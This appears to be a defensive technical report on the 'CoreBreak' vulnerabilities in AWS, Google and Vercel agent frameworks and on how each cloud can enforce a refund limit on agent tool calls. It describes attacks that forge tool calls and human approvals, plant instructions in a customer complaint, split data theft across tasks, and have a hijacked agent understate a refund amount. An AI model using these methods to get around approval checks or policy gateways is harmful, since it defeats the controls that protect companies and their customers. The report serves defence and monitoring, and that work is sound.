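Neither content filters nor instructions such as "never refund more than $100" could stop this attack, because it bypassed the model. For the same reason, testing how well an agent refused bad requests would not have revealed a company's exposure to CoreBreak.

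Limits outside the model were more useful, because a forged call could still do only what the tool and its account allowed. AWS's *Security and access controls* says that customers who route tools through AgentCore's gateway can apply rules to every call that passes through it, which should include forged ones.

### How the flaws differed

AWS's flaw was in the AgentCore harness, a managed service that runs an agent's whole cycle of model calls and tool calls. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message in a request contained a tool call, the harness could run that tool without calling the model. The caller had to be logged in and could use only the tools the customer had set up on that harness. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-18830* classifies the flaw as remote code execution, which is accurate only if one of those tools can run code or commands.

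The login requirement offers less protection than it seems to. If the retailer used the harness for its public chatbot, its web server would log in to the harness, and shoppers would not need to. If the server forwarded whatever a shopper's browser sent, it could have passed on a forged tool call under its own login.

Google's flaw was in the Python version of its agent framework, the Agent Development Kit (ADK). ADK lets developers require a person's approval before a tool runs. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the framework didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed approval, or that the approved details matched the original call. An attacker who could insert events into the agent's session history could therefore forge an approval.

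Suppose the retailer required a manager to approve large refunds. The model might have requested a $600 refund, and a forged approval could have changed the amount to $6,000. As trackr.live points out, an approval record from before the fix doesn't prove that the action a person approved was the one that ran. A retailer that relies on those records for audits should compare them with the refunds in Salesforce.

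ADK had a related problem in its "resumable" mode, which lets a paused agent continue later. According to trackr.live, ADK also accepted tool calls inside events from the user in this mode. Google fixed both problems in the same release.

Vercel's flaws were in two packages that connect its agent software to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. These agents work in a sandbox but can call tools on the host machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* explain that the packages trusted any program whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Malicious code in the sandbox could therefore use the host's tools, for example to look up secrets or deploy software. The attack worked only on Linux, during an active session that offered host tools, and after the attacker had got code into the sandbox.

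| Product | CVE number | Severity out of 10 | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830 | 8.6 | AWS updated its service by 31 July |
| Google ADK for Python | CVE-2026-18236 | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, released 16 July |
| Vercel harness-codex | CVE-2026-64650 | 6.3 | Version 1.0.29, released 10 July |
| Vercel harness-opencode | CVE-2026-64651 | 6.3 | Version 1.0.28, released 10 July |

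A CVE number identifies a flaw listed in a public catalogue. The scores use version 4.0 of a standard severity scale. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) gives the AWS flaw 8.1 because it uses an older version of the scale.

These scores are a poor guide to any one company's risk. Google's 9.3 is based on an attacker who needs no login, but trackr.live notes that this depends on how the customer built the application. The possible damage also depends on which tools the agent has.

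### Evidence of real attacks

None of the sources describes a real attack using any of the four flaws, and in August trackr.live found no public evidence of attacks. The vendors learned of the flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately so that the vendor can fix it before it is made public. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) lists the estimated probability of exploitation for the AWS flaw as below 1% and shows that the flaw was not on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

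dbugs' *PT-2026-61722 · Npm · @Ai-Sdk/Harness-Opencode* mentions reports of real incidents involving Vercel's Codex package. Neither NVD nor trackr.live mentions any, so the claim is unconfirmed. But the lack of reports elsewhere is only weak evidence of safety, because a forged call can look like ordinary tool use in the logs.

### What customers had to do

Customers of AWS's harness did not need to do anything, because AWS changed the service itself. According to AWS's documentation as of late November, the harness rejects any request whose last message contains a tool call, regardless of the tool.

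AWS changed its position. According to a June copy of its documentation, it told customers that the harness trusted all input and did not filter it. Two months later, AWS treated the harness's acceptance of tool calls from callers as a vulnerability.

The fix is also narrow, because the harness still passes on some model settings without checking them. AWS warns that callers who control these settings can redirect the agent's requests, including its session credentials, to an address of their choice. Callers may also be able to supply their own skills for the agent to load. The retailer's web server should therefore send the harness only the text the shopper typed, and set everything else itself.

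Google's customers had to upgrade ADK, and version 2.5.0 is no longer enough. In September, Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026) listed a separate flaw, with a score of 10, in versions 2.0.0 to 2.6.0. It affects ADK's web tool when pytest, a common testing package, is also present. Version 2.7.0 fixes the flaw, so a company that upgraded in July had to upgrade again less than two months later.

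Installing a new version of the framework on a developer's laptop doesn't update agents that are already running. For an earlier ADK flaw, Genevois Informatique's *Remote Code Execution in Google Agent Development Kit (ADK)* reproduces Google's notice that customers must redeploy the upgraded kit to production. If the retailer built its customer-service agent with ADK, it would have to redeploy the agent even though Google operates the runtime, because the framework is part of the retailer's code.

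Vercel's customers also had to upgrade. Those who couldn't do so right away could avoid running the coding agents on untrusted code, or remove sensitive tools from the host.

### The open-source Strands kit

Developers who use Strands, the open-source framework underneath AWS's harness, may have to write the check themselves. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* says the framework trusts the messages it receives. In the Python version, if the latest message contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool "with no model call in between".

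In early August, trackr.live found that the code still worked this way, and that Strands had neither a CVE number nor a patched version for the flaw. In late November, AWS still said in its documentation that AgentCore Runtime offers "no server-side protection" against such input when customers use it without the harness. Those customers have to make sure the prompt is plain text, and reject or remove any tool calls before the framework receives them.

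If a developer removes a tool call by deleting only the last message, the message before it may contain another, so the code has to keep checking until the last message contains none. Even then, a caller could insert a false tool result, such as a record that a customer had returned a lamp, and the model might approve a refund because of it. Strands therefore recommends that applications build the message history themselves instead of accepting it from callers.

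It is debatable whether Strands has a vulnerability. The feature has a legitimate use in resuming an agent that stopped before running a tool. trackr.live argues that it becomes dangerous only when an application passes in messages from outsiders, and that this is the application developer's mistake. That is a fair reading of the documentation, but AWS's own harness let callers' tool calls through to the framework, so less experienced developers could easily do the same. Strands would be safer if it refused such calls unless the developer had turned on resuming.

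### Tracking framework versions in each cloud

After CoreBreak, a company had to find out which of its agents used the affected software. A list of agents and their owners isn't enough, because two agents on the same Google runtime could use different versions of ADK, or one might not use it at all.

Wiz's scans can identify frameworks, but a platform has to check the version running in production as well as the one in the source code. If the retailer's code specifies ADK 2.7.0 but nobody has redeployed the agent since June, a scan of the code alone would wrongly report the agent as fixed.

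Errors in public databases make this harder. NVD's description of CVE-2026-64650 names the OpenCode package, but the title of Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) shows that the flaw is in the Codex package. A scanner that relied on NVD's description could miss an old Codex package and wrongly flag version 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package, which is already fixed. NVD's description of the Google flaw doesn't give a fixed version.

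New flaws also appear often enough that a yearly review would miss many of them. Between 31 July and 25 August, AWS published four bulletins about ready-made tools for Strands. *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns credentials for web requests, and *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) concerns the separation of agents' memories. *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) and *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) describe ways to bypass human approval of code or commands.

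AWS's separate Python kit for AgentCore also needs tracking. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12530* lists a flaw in versions from 1.1.3 up to but not including 1.6.1. In September, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported flaws in the kit that could let attackers run commands in agents' sandboxes.

Customers of a managed service such as the harness have no version number to check. trackr.live suggests sending the harness a harmless request for a tool that doesn't exist, confirming that the harness rejects it, and keeping the response as evidence. It recommends repeating this test every quarter.

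### Matching tool executions to model responses

Version tracking finds only known flaws. A company can look for unknown flaws of the same kind by checking its logs for a model's request before each tool execution. If a refund has no such request, the company should investigate.

Wiz monitors model calls partly because every agent has to make them. But the forged tool call in CoreBreak leaves no record at the model, so a protection platform also needs records of tool executions and has to compare them with records of model calls.

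On AWS's harness, these records appear automatically in traces, which list the steps the agent took to handle a request. According to trackr.live, customers must first turn on Transaction Search once for each AWS account. Otherwise they see no traces and may assume the agent is idle. CloudTrail, AWS's general audit log, shows who called the harness but may not include the message.

A simple search from trackr.live flags a trace if its first tool ran before its first model call. Suppose the retailer's model asks for an order lookup, the framework runs it, and a forged call then triggers a refund. The search would miss the refund because the trace began normally, and trackr.live acknowledges this weakness. A better rule would match every tool run to its own model request, comparing the tool's name and details such as the refund amount.

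The retailer would have to match model responses logged at AWS with tool executions logged at Google. Tool calls in AWS's format carry an ID. If the framework records this ID when it runs the tool, the retailer can match the records without relying on the two companies' timestamps.

Incomplete logs would cause false alarms. If the agents ran tools 100,000 times a day and the logs lost 1% of the model's requests, about 1,000 legitimate executions would look forged. False alarms can also occur when a tool runs in the customer's own code between two requests to the harness, because the model's request may be in an earlier trace than the result. A search that uses the wrong name for tool executions finds nothing, which is harder to notice than a false alarm because it looks the same as having no attacks. The retailer should first test its search on a trace that it knows contains a tool execution.

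Matching doesn't detect prompt injection, because in that case the model did request the tool. It also detects a forged refund only after the money has gone, unless the framework does the matching before running the tool. Since Vercel's fix, its packages do this by accepting a tool request only with a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches the name and input of a call they received from the model.

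## One rule for tool calls written for three clouds

A rule at a gateway can stop a bad refund before the retailer pays it, if the gateway can read the amount. Suppose the retailer's support clerks use an agent that issues refunds, with one copy running on each of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry. The retailer wants the same rule on all three: an agent acting for a support clerk may issue refunds under $500 and do nothing else. The clerk looks up the order and gives the agent the order number, so the agent needs only the refund tool.

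To enforce this rule, each cloud has to check who is asking, which tool the agent is trying to use and the refund amount. It also has to refuse everything the rule doesn't cover.

### AWS: AgentCore Policy and Cedar

AWS's AgentCore has a feature for such rules, called Policy. In March 2026, AWS announced its general availability in thirteen regions, including Frankfurt (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions, and store them in a policy engine, which they attach to an AgentCore gateway. The gateway submits each tool call to the engine and forwards the call only if the engine allows it.

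Cedar describes every request in four parts. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway fills them in like this:

- The principal is the user identified by the login token that comes with the call.
- The action is the tool.
- The resource is the gateway itself.
- The context holds the tool call's arguments, such as the order number and the amount.

The token can also contain facts about the user, such as a job role, which the gateway attaches to the principal as tags. With the gateway's name shortened, the retailer's rule could look like this:

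```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"clerk-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support_clerk" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

If a clerk's agent requests a refund of $499, the role, tool and gateway all match and the amount is less than $500, so the rule permits the call. At $500 the last condition is false, so the rule doesn't apply. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and the gateway refuses the refund. The same default blocks anything else the agent tries, such as deleting a customer record.

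A Cedar rule can also start with "forbid", and one matching forbid overrides any number of permits. Adding a forbid rule would make the limit harder to undo by accident. A colleague might later permit all staff to refund up to $1,000, for example. A clerk's $500 refund would then go through unless the retailer had also forbidden clerks' refunds of $500 or more.

Rules that forbid actions can also have unintended effects. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Gold customers then get no refunds. The Cedar Analysis tool can find this conflict because it converts the rules into mathematical formulas. It also finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold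 and platinum.

The gateway gets the clerk's role from the login token, which the model can't alter, but it gets the amount from the model's tool call. This is safe because the tool pays out the same amount that the rule checked. A limit on the age of an order would be weaker. AWS shows a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the model supplies that date in the tool call, so an agent under an attacker's influence could pass the check with a false date. AWS's overview also lists date comparisons as unsupported, so the retailer should test whether such a rule works.

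The retailer has to know the unit and currency of the amount in the call. If the refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 500 stops every refund of $5 or more. If the tool also serves the German shop, the rule has to check the currency. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, so an amount like $499.99 needs Cedar's decimal type.

The rule also checks each call separately, so an agent could issue three refunds of $499. AWS has a newer language for this problem, Dogwood, which InfoQ (2026) describes as a way to express what a sequence of calls "is allowed to add up to". According to AWS, Dogwood rules can count earlier calls or add up their amounts, but only within one session. The customer's software generates the session ID and sends it with each request. If the retailer started a new session for every chat, a clerk could get around a daily limit by opening another chat. The retailer's code should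 choose the ID without any input from the model.

The gateway also hides tools that the rules never allow. When the agent requests a list of tools, the list omits the deletion tool but includes the refund tool, because the rules allow some refunds.

But if a developer gives the agent its own Salesforce password, the agent can bypass the gateway and issue refunds of any size. The retailer also has to set the engine to enforce its decisions, because the testing mode only logs them.

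### Google Cloud: permissions without the amount

Google's Agent Gateway handles traffic between users and agents, and between agents and their tools. For outgoing calls, the principal is the agent, which the gateway recognises by its Agent Identity. Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP) then checks the call against the customer's policies in IAM, Google Cloud's permission system.

Google Cloud's Agent Gateway denies access by default, as Cedar does. According to the *Agent Gateway overview*, it allows only traffic that an IAM policy explicitly authorises. It also blocks tools that aren't in the company's agent registry, unless the customer chooses to allow them. As in Cedar, deny rules override allow rules.

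Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* lists everything a policy can test. For an MCP tool, this includes the server, the tool's name, and labels that mark the tool as read-only or destructive. The arguments of the call aren't on the list. The retailer can therefore write an allow rule with this condition:

```
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.tool.name == 'issue_refund'
```

This lets the agent use only the refund tool, but it allows a refund of any size, whether $499, $500 or $50,000. Google also has separate allow and deny policies, which it no longer recommends for new rules. Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview* lists similar attributes for those policies, and they don't include the tool call's arguments either.

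The condition also can't check that the agent is acting for a support clerk, because the list has no attribute for the user. If a warehouse worker used the same agent, IAM would treat the request the same way. The retailer could deploy a separate agent for clerks, but it would need another way to control who can open it, because the gateway doesn't enforce IAM policies on incoming traffic.

Even the tool's name is available only for MCP traffic. If the agent called Salesforce's ordinary web API, the retailer could restrict the address and the type of request, but a refund might use the same address and request type as other changes to an order.

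### Google Cloud: rules in plain English

Google offers a second kind of rule that can depend on the amount, called a semantic governance policy. The retailer would write something like "Allow refunds only if the amount is less than $500." According to Google Cloud, a language model applies this rule directly, without a translation into a policy language. The model reads the rule along with the user's request, the conversation so far, the available tools and the proposed tool call, and returns a verdict. In Google's example, a rule against automated refunds above $75 stops an agent from refunding an $89 order.

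Under the retailer's rule, the model should allow $499 and refuse $500. It very probably will, but without the guarantee that Cedar's arithmetic provides. The rule's wording also affects the result. Google Cloud's guide to writing these rules advises customers to give exact limits, use the tool's parameter names and avoid phrases such as "try to avoid". It also warns against words like "reasonable" and "expensive", which the model handles less well than specific numbers.

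These policies can accept a user's unverified claim of approval. In an example from the same guide, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. The user types that a manager has approved the campaign and its $50,000 budget, and the policy engine allows the campaign to start after checking only that the conversation mentions an approval. If the retailer let clerks exceed $500 with a manager's approval, a clerk could falsely claim to have it. In Cedar, the retailer could instead require a role that only the login system can grant.

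Unlike Cedar's refund rule, Google's engine for semantic policies also checks by default whether a tool call matches what the user wanted. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to summarise a complaint, and the complaint contains a planted instruction to refund $300. Cedar permits the refund because the clerk has the right role and the amount is below the limit, but Google's engine should refuse it because the clerk asked only for a summary.

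When the model's reply proposes a tool call, the gateway sends the proposal to the engine. If the engine rejects it, the gateway removes it before the agent receives it. This check would miss a CoreBreak-style forged call, which never appears in a model's reply. IAM would check the forged call on its way to the tool, but would allow it as an ordinary use of the refund tool. AWS's gateway reads the call itself, so it would apply the $500 limit to a forged call.

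The engine can read replies in several companies' formats, including Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but not Bedrock's own. The retailer's original customer-service agent runs at Google and gets its model from Bedrock, so the retailer might have to change how the agent calls the model before the engine could check the agent's replies. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the engine doesn't support streamed replies, in which the model sends its text piece by piece. It was available in four American and four European regions, none of them in Germany.

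Agents also need an Agent Identity and a connection to the gateway at deployment. Customers can't add these later, so they have to redeploy any agent that lacks either.

Each check uses a model, which takes time and money. A sample log entry in Google's guide shows 1,859 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) for a single refund. The entry also records the verdict and the reason the model gave, which would help the retailer investigate a wrong decision.

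### Google Cloud: an exact limit with the retailer's own program

The retailer can enforce an exact limit at Google if it writes the check itself. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes how the gateway can send the full content of a call to a program that the customer runs. The program could read the amount, compare it with 500 and have the gateway block the call if it breaks the limit. Since Cedar is open source, the program could evaluate the same Cedar rule that the retailer uses on AWS if it first converted Google's request into Cedar's four parts.

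The retailer would then have to maintain another service and decide whether calls go through when the program doesn't respond. Google's sample settings allow one second and then block the call. The gateway doesn't verify the program's security certificate, so Google advises keeping the program inside the customer's private network. A gateway for outgoing traffic can have at most four such custom policies, and Google's own IAM and content checks count toward that limit.

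### Microsoft: controls on agents and tools in Foundry

According to Microsoft (2026), every agent in Foundry gets an Entra Agent ID. The agent can reach other services with its own permissions or with those of the signed-in user, which Microsoft calls "on-behalf-of-user" delegation. This delegation comes close to the phrase "acting for a support clerk". If a clerk can't delete records in a connected service, an agent using the clerk's permissions can't either. But delegation doesn't add a $500 limit if clerks can issue larger refunds themselves.

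The retailer might put that limit in several places in Foundry. Azure Policy, which enforces a company's standards across its Microsoft cloud accounts, can check how developers have configured their agents and restrict those agents to approved tool types and MCP servers. The retailer could use it to help keep a deletion tool away from the clerks' agent, but it doesn't check individual refunds. Microsoft says that Foundry's control plane, its central administration area, also lets companies set standard guardrails for all their agents and correct many configurations at once.

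Individual calls can pass through an AI gateway, which is in preview for MCP tools. It uses API Management, Microsoft's general product for controlling web traffic. Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* gives example rules that limit calls to 60 a minute, accept only certain network addresses or remove sensitive headers. None of them depends on the tool's arguments, so with only these rules, refunds of $499 and $500 would both go through.

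API Management's rules can contain small pieces of code that can read the body of ordinary web requests. A skilled developer could therefore probably write a rule that finds the amount in a tool call and rejects any call for $500 or more. Microsoft's guide doesn't show how to do this, so the retailer would have to build and test the rule without much help.

A larger problem is that many tools never reach this gateway. It handles only MCP tools created in the Foundry portal after the gateway was connected. Older tools keep calling their servers directly until they are recreated. Tools that developers add in code also bypass the gateway, as do SharePoint tools, tools that use Microsoft's managed login, and tools defined by an OpenAPI file, a common format for describing web services. If the retailer's refund tool were in one of these groups, the gateway's rule would not apply to it.

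Guardrails are another candidate because they can inspect a tool call before the agent makes it, a feature still in preview. In Microsoft's example, a user tells a support agent to export all customer records, and the guardrail flags this as an attempt to steal data. But the guardrail checks for known kinds of risk, and a $600 refund isn't one of them. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists guardrails with custom rules, which may eventually fill the gap but were only in private preview in late November. Microsoft also warns that some preview controls don't take effect on agents, even when an administrator has added them to an agent's guardrail.

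Developers can put an exact check next to the agent instead. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced the Agent Control Specification, an open format for fixed rules at five points in an agent's work, including when it runs a tool. Foundry's other controls are also changing quickly. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) highlighted a standalone Azure AI Gateway among the November announcements.

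### The controls compared

The table covers each provider's ready-made controls and leaves out programs that the retailer would write itself.

| | AWS: AgentCore Policy | Google: IAM at the gateway | Google: semantic governance | Microsoft: Foundry's AI gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user in the login token | The agent | The agent; the user only as the conversation describes them | Depends on the login method; a shared key identifies no one |
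| Can a rule use the arguments? | Yes | No | Yes, as a model interprets them | No example in Microsoft's guide |
| Default | Deny | Deny | Allow, unless the call breaks a rule or doesn't match the request | Allow |
| When rules conflict | Forbid wins | Deny wins | Any denial blocks the call | Any rejection blocks the call |
| What escapes | Calls outside the gateway | Agents without a gateway connection | Also streamed replies, unsupported model formats and forged calls | Older tools and several other types |
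| If the check fails | No answer in AWS's overview | Customer's choice; sample settings block | Customer's choice; sample settings block | No answer in Microsoft's guide |
| Log | Every decision | Network telemetry; in test mode, also calls that a rule would have blocked | Verdict, reason and tokens used | Gateway traffic, but no tool traces |

On AWS and Microsoft, refunds would probably stop if the whole gateway went down, because the agent reaches its tools through the gateway's address. It is less clear what happens if the gateway stays up but the part that evaluates the rules fails. The retailer should ask both companies whether calls would then go through unchecked.

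Microsoft's log has the most serious gap. It can show that the agent called the refund tool and whether the gateway rejected the call. For details such as the amount, Microsoft refers customers to the logs of the MCP server, which another company may run.

### Differences that translation can and can't fix

Some of these differences are only in notation. AWS treats the refund tool as an action and writes "forbid", while Google treats the tool's name as an attribute of a destination and writes "deny". Both block by default and let a prohibition override a permission, so a simple program could translate "this agent may use the refund tool and nothing else" from Cedar into Google's format without changing what it allows. The program could also convert dollars to cents.

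Microsoft's permissive default means more work for the retailer, which has to restrict the agent to approved tools and make sure that each one passes through the gateway. The retailer can still reach the same result, though it may have to recreate some tools.

The limit on the amount can't be translated, because Google's IAM has nowhere to put it. A program translating the Cedar rule could leave out the condition, which would allow a $50,000 refund, or leave out the refund tool, which would stop every refund. Either result would be a valid IAM policy, so the translation might finish without an error even though it had changed the retailer's rule. An administrator who read "refunds: allowed for agent" in Google's console would have no reason to suspect that a limit was missing.

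The retailer could instead write the rule as a semantic policy, in an English sentence that closely matches the Cedar rule. But a model can misjudge a request, whereas Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request. The semantic policy would also come with the check on the user's intent, unless the retailer switched it off, so Google would refuse some refunds under $500 that AWS permits.

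"Acting for a support clerk" also means something different on each cloud. AWS checks the user's role, Google's IAM checks the agent, and Microsoft can check either or neither, depending on how the tool handles logins. If a warehouse worker opened the clerks' agent and asked for a $200 refund, AWS would refuse it and Google's IAM would allow it. Renaming fields can't fix this, because one system never receives the information that the other checks.

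Rules that cover several refunds also differ. Dogwood adds up the amounts in a session. Google's engine can read earlier turns of the conversation, and Google suggests a rule that limits account credits to $50 "per interaction", but a model has to keep track of the total. Microsoft's example limits the number of calls per minute, so an agent that kept to 60 refunds a minute could still pay out $29,940 in that minute if each refund were $499.

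### The case for each cloud's own controls

Despite these mismatches, the retailer has good reasons to use the native controls. The providers already operate the gateways and identity systems, and they can connect the two more securely than an outsider could. Google's gateway, for example, verifies the agent's certificate before it applies any rule. As with content filters, separate controls also mean the retailer doesn't depend on one outside service for all three copies.

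The differences between the controls are also useful. Cedar Analysis can prove that a set of rules contains no conflict of a certain kind. Google's intent check can stop a small refund prompted by instructions an attacker has planted in a complaint. If the retailer used only the built-in features that all three clouds share, its rule would lose the $500 limit and say only "the agent may use the refund tool".

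AWS argues that such controls should sit outside both the model and the tools, because checks written into the code of many tools are hard to audit. The argument is convincing for a company with hundreds of tools, and it applies equally to Google's and Microsoft's gateways.

The drawback is that the retailer has to learn three systems and keep three versions of the rule consistent. This drawback is small for a company with nearly all its agents in one cloud, because it can use the native controls there and keep agents that move money out of the other clouds.

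### Identical outcomes by different means

The retailer doesn't need identical rules if it can get identical results. A customer who receives a $500 refund by mistake doesn't care which policy language let it through. The retailer could therefore write down a set of test calls with the result it expects, and run them against all three copies of the agent, using harmless test orders:

| Test call | Expected result |
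|---|---|
| $499 refund for a support clerk | Paid |
| $500 refund for a support clerk | Refused |
| $499 refund for a warehouse worker | Refused |
| Deletion of a customer record | Refused |
| $500 refund with the policy check unavailable | Refused |

Each cloud could pass the tests in its own way, with Cedar on AWS, the retailer's own checking program at Google, and custom code in API Management at Microsoft. The tests should send some calls straight to the gateway, bypassing the model. Otherwise a cautious model might decline the $500 refund on its own, and the retailer wouldn't learn whether the rule works.

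For an exact rule, a few tests on either side of the limit are enough, because the same comparison always gives the same result. A rule that a model judges needs far more tests. If Google's engine correctly refused 100 excessive refunds in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 tests without an error. At 1,859 tokens each, those tests would use about 5.6 million tokens. Even then, the result would apply only to refunds like those tested, and an attacker would look for wording that the tests had missed.

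The retailer should therefore use the semantic policy alongside an exact limit, not instead of one. An occasional mistake in judging intent is tolerable if another check has already capped the refund at $499.99.

The refund tool may be the most reliable place to enforce the cap. All three agents could call one small refund service owned by the retailer. It would refuse refunds of $500 or more and hold the only Salesforce account that can issue them. The limit would then apply even to forged tool calls and calls that had bypassed a gateway. AWS's objection to scattered checks matters little when there is only one tool to audit, but it would matter more with each additional tool that needed its own limit.

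The service would still have to check that the request came from a support clerk. AWS, Google and Microsoft each use their own kind of token to prove the identity of a user or an agent, so the retailer would have to make its service accept all three and forward the clerk's identity wherever the token identifies only the agent. Without this check, the $500 limit would still apply in every cloud, but anyone who could open the agent could issue refunds below it.

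## Proposals for a single policy layer above the clouds

The retailer can enforce its refund limit in one place because a refund is a single action. Other rules concern several actions, which may take place in different clouds. Researchers and start-ups have proposed a policy layer above the clouds for such rules. Every platform would send this layer a description of each action before carrying it out, and the layer would check the action against one set of rules. The motive, according to *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), is that AWS, Microsoft, Google and IBM all now sell AI governance functions, but customers still have to work out how to fit them together.

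### Rules over a sequence of actions

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) formally define such rules in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. All three work for Kyvvu, which is building a product of this kind, and their paper contains no experiments.

They call the steps an agent has taken on a task its execution path. Each step has a type (a model call, a tool call or a handover to another agent), an input and an output. A policy is then a function with four inputs:

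```
π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

- A is the agent, with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
- P is the path so far.
- s* is the action the agent wants to take next, including its input.
- Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents.

Before an action runs, a policy engine calculates the probability that it would break a rule, then allows the action, blocks it or pauses it, for example to ask a person. The same inputs must always give the same probability, so that an auditor can recompute an old decision. Google's semantic governance policies wouldn't meet this requirement, because a language model judges each call.

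Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It depends only on the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. The retailer's Cedar rule also uses the refund amount, but it still ignores P and Σ. A rule on single calls therefore returns the same value whatever the agent did earlier. A path rule can do everything a single-call rule can by ignoring the path, and it can also take the agent's earlier actions into account.

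Suppose the retailer's office staff have an agent that can read customer records and email suppliers. Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy for this situation. The company assigns each kind of data a sensitivity level, and the engine records the highest level the agent has accessed during the task. When the agent tries to send something outside the company, the policy scores the action by dividing that level by the scale's maximum. In this example, the maximum is 4, customer records are at level 3, and the retailer blocks any action that scores 0.5 or more.

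| Proposed action | Highest level so far | Rule on single calls | Path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a supplier | 0 | Allowed | 0 ÷ 4 = 0, allowed |
| Read customer records | 0 | Allowed | 0, allowed, because nothing leaves the company |
| Email the same supplier again | 3 | Allowed | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, blocked |

The two emails could be identical, word for word. The engine treats them differently only because the agent read customer records in between.

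The rule is also crude, because it checks whether the agent has read customer records, not whether the email contains any of them. If an employee looked up an order and then asked the assistant to email a supplier about packaging, the rule would block the email. It would be unworkable for the customer-service agent, which reads a customer's record before almost every reply. The retailer could protect that agent more simply with an email tool that finds the recipient from the order number, so that the model never chooses the address. A path rule is worth using when both steps have to stay open-ended, as they do for the office assistant.

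An attacker could also split the theft across two tasks, because the engine records the highest level separately for each one. An injected instruction could make the assistant save customer records in its memory, then email them during a later task with a clean history. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling items in an agent's memory with their source. A label marking the records as customer data would still be attached in the later task. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan ways around the rules, and admit that this assumption is fragile.

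The engine combines the scores from several policies by calculating the chance that an action breaks at least one of them, which is 1 minus the product of the chances that it complies with each. If five policies each return 0.15, the combined score is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 0.56, so the retailer's engine blocks the action even though each individual score is low. The formula is correct only if the violations are independent. Kyvvu's own scores are severity ratings that the company hasn't yet checked against real violations, so a threshold of 0.5 is a setting to tune rather than a measure of risk.

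### The same sequence in two clouds

Suppose the retailer splits the assistant into two agents. One runs on Google Cloud, reads customer records in Salesforce and passes a summary to the other, which runs on AWS and emails suppliers. Google's gateway checks and allows the read, and AWS's gateway checks and allows the email, but neither has a record of the other step. AWS's Dogwood rules wouldn't catch this sequence either, because they cover only one AWS session.

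With a shared layer, the check could work like this:

1. The agent at Google asks to read the records. The layer allows it and notes in the shared record Σ that task 812 has reached level 3.
2. The agent passes its summary to the agent at AWS, along with the task number.
3. The agent at AWS asks to send the email. The layer looks up task 812, calculates 0.75 and tells the gateway at AWS to refuse.

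The agent at AWS has to keep the same task number after the handover. If it starts a new task, that task has no history and the email is sent. The retailer's software should therefore pass on the number, without relying on the model to do it. Kaptein and colleagues say that agents should pass on at least the highest sensitivity level, but they consider the details unsolved.

A layer that serves several clouds may keep a copy of the shared record in each, and these copies can be briefly out of date. If an update takes 200 milliseconds to reach the copy at AWS and the email request arrives after 100, the layer still finds level 0 and allows the email. Kyvvu's system accepts such delays, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. The layer could wait until all copies match, but that would slow down every sensitive call.

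### Translating events into one form

AWS, Google and Microsoft describe a tool call in different ways, so the layer needs a translator. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, convert every event into a principal, an action, a resource, a context and metadata. The first four come from Cedar. A $600 refund might become:

- principal: the clerk
- action: finance:refund
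- resource: order 1042
- context: amount = 600
- metadata: the request's ID and the software that sent it

The engine then returns "allow", "deny" or "approve", where "approve" means a person has to decide. As in Cedar, denials take priority and the default is to deny. Raghav and colleagues work for SuperAgentX AI, which sells software for agents.

They state that every event has exactly one translation. The same event is therefore always translated the same way, but different events can share a translation. For example, Google's IAM rules can't test the refund amount. If the layer received only the fields those rules can test, refunds of $499 and $50,000 would both arrive as "this agent, finance:refund", and no rule could allow one and block the other. The retailer could have Google's gateway send the full call, but the retailer's own software would still have to add the clerk's identity.

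The effect of a missing field depends on how the retailer wrote the rule. Suppose the engine treats any comparison with a missing amount as false. The rule "allow refunds if the amount is under $500" then allows none of Google's refunds, which is inconvenient but safe. The rule "allow refunds, but deny them if the amount is $500 or more" allows all of them, because the denial never applies. The two rules give the same results when the amount is present, so a test with complete data wouldn't reveal the difference. It is safer to put limits in the rules that allow something, or to send incomplete requests to a person.

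Letting the agent fill in missing fields would be a mistake. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker may manipulate the context an agent supplies. For example, a hijacked agent could report a $50,000 refund as $50.

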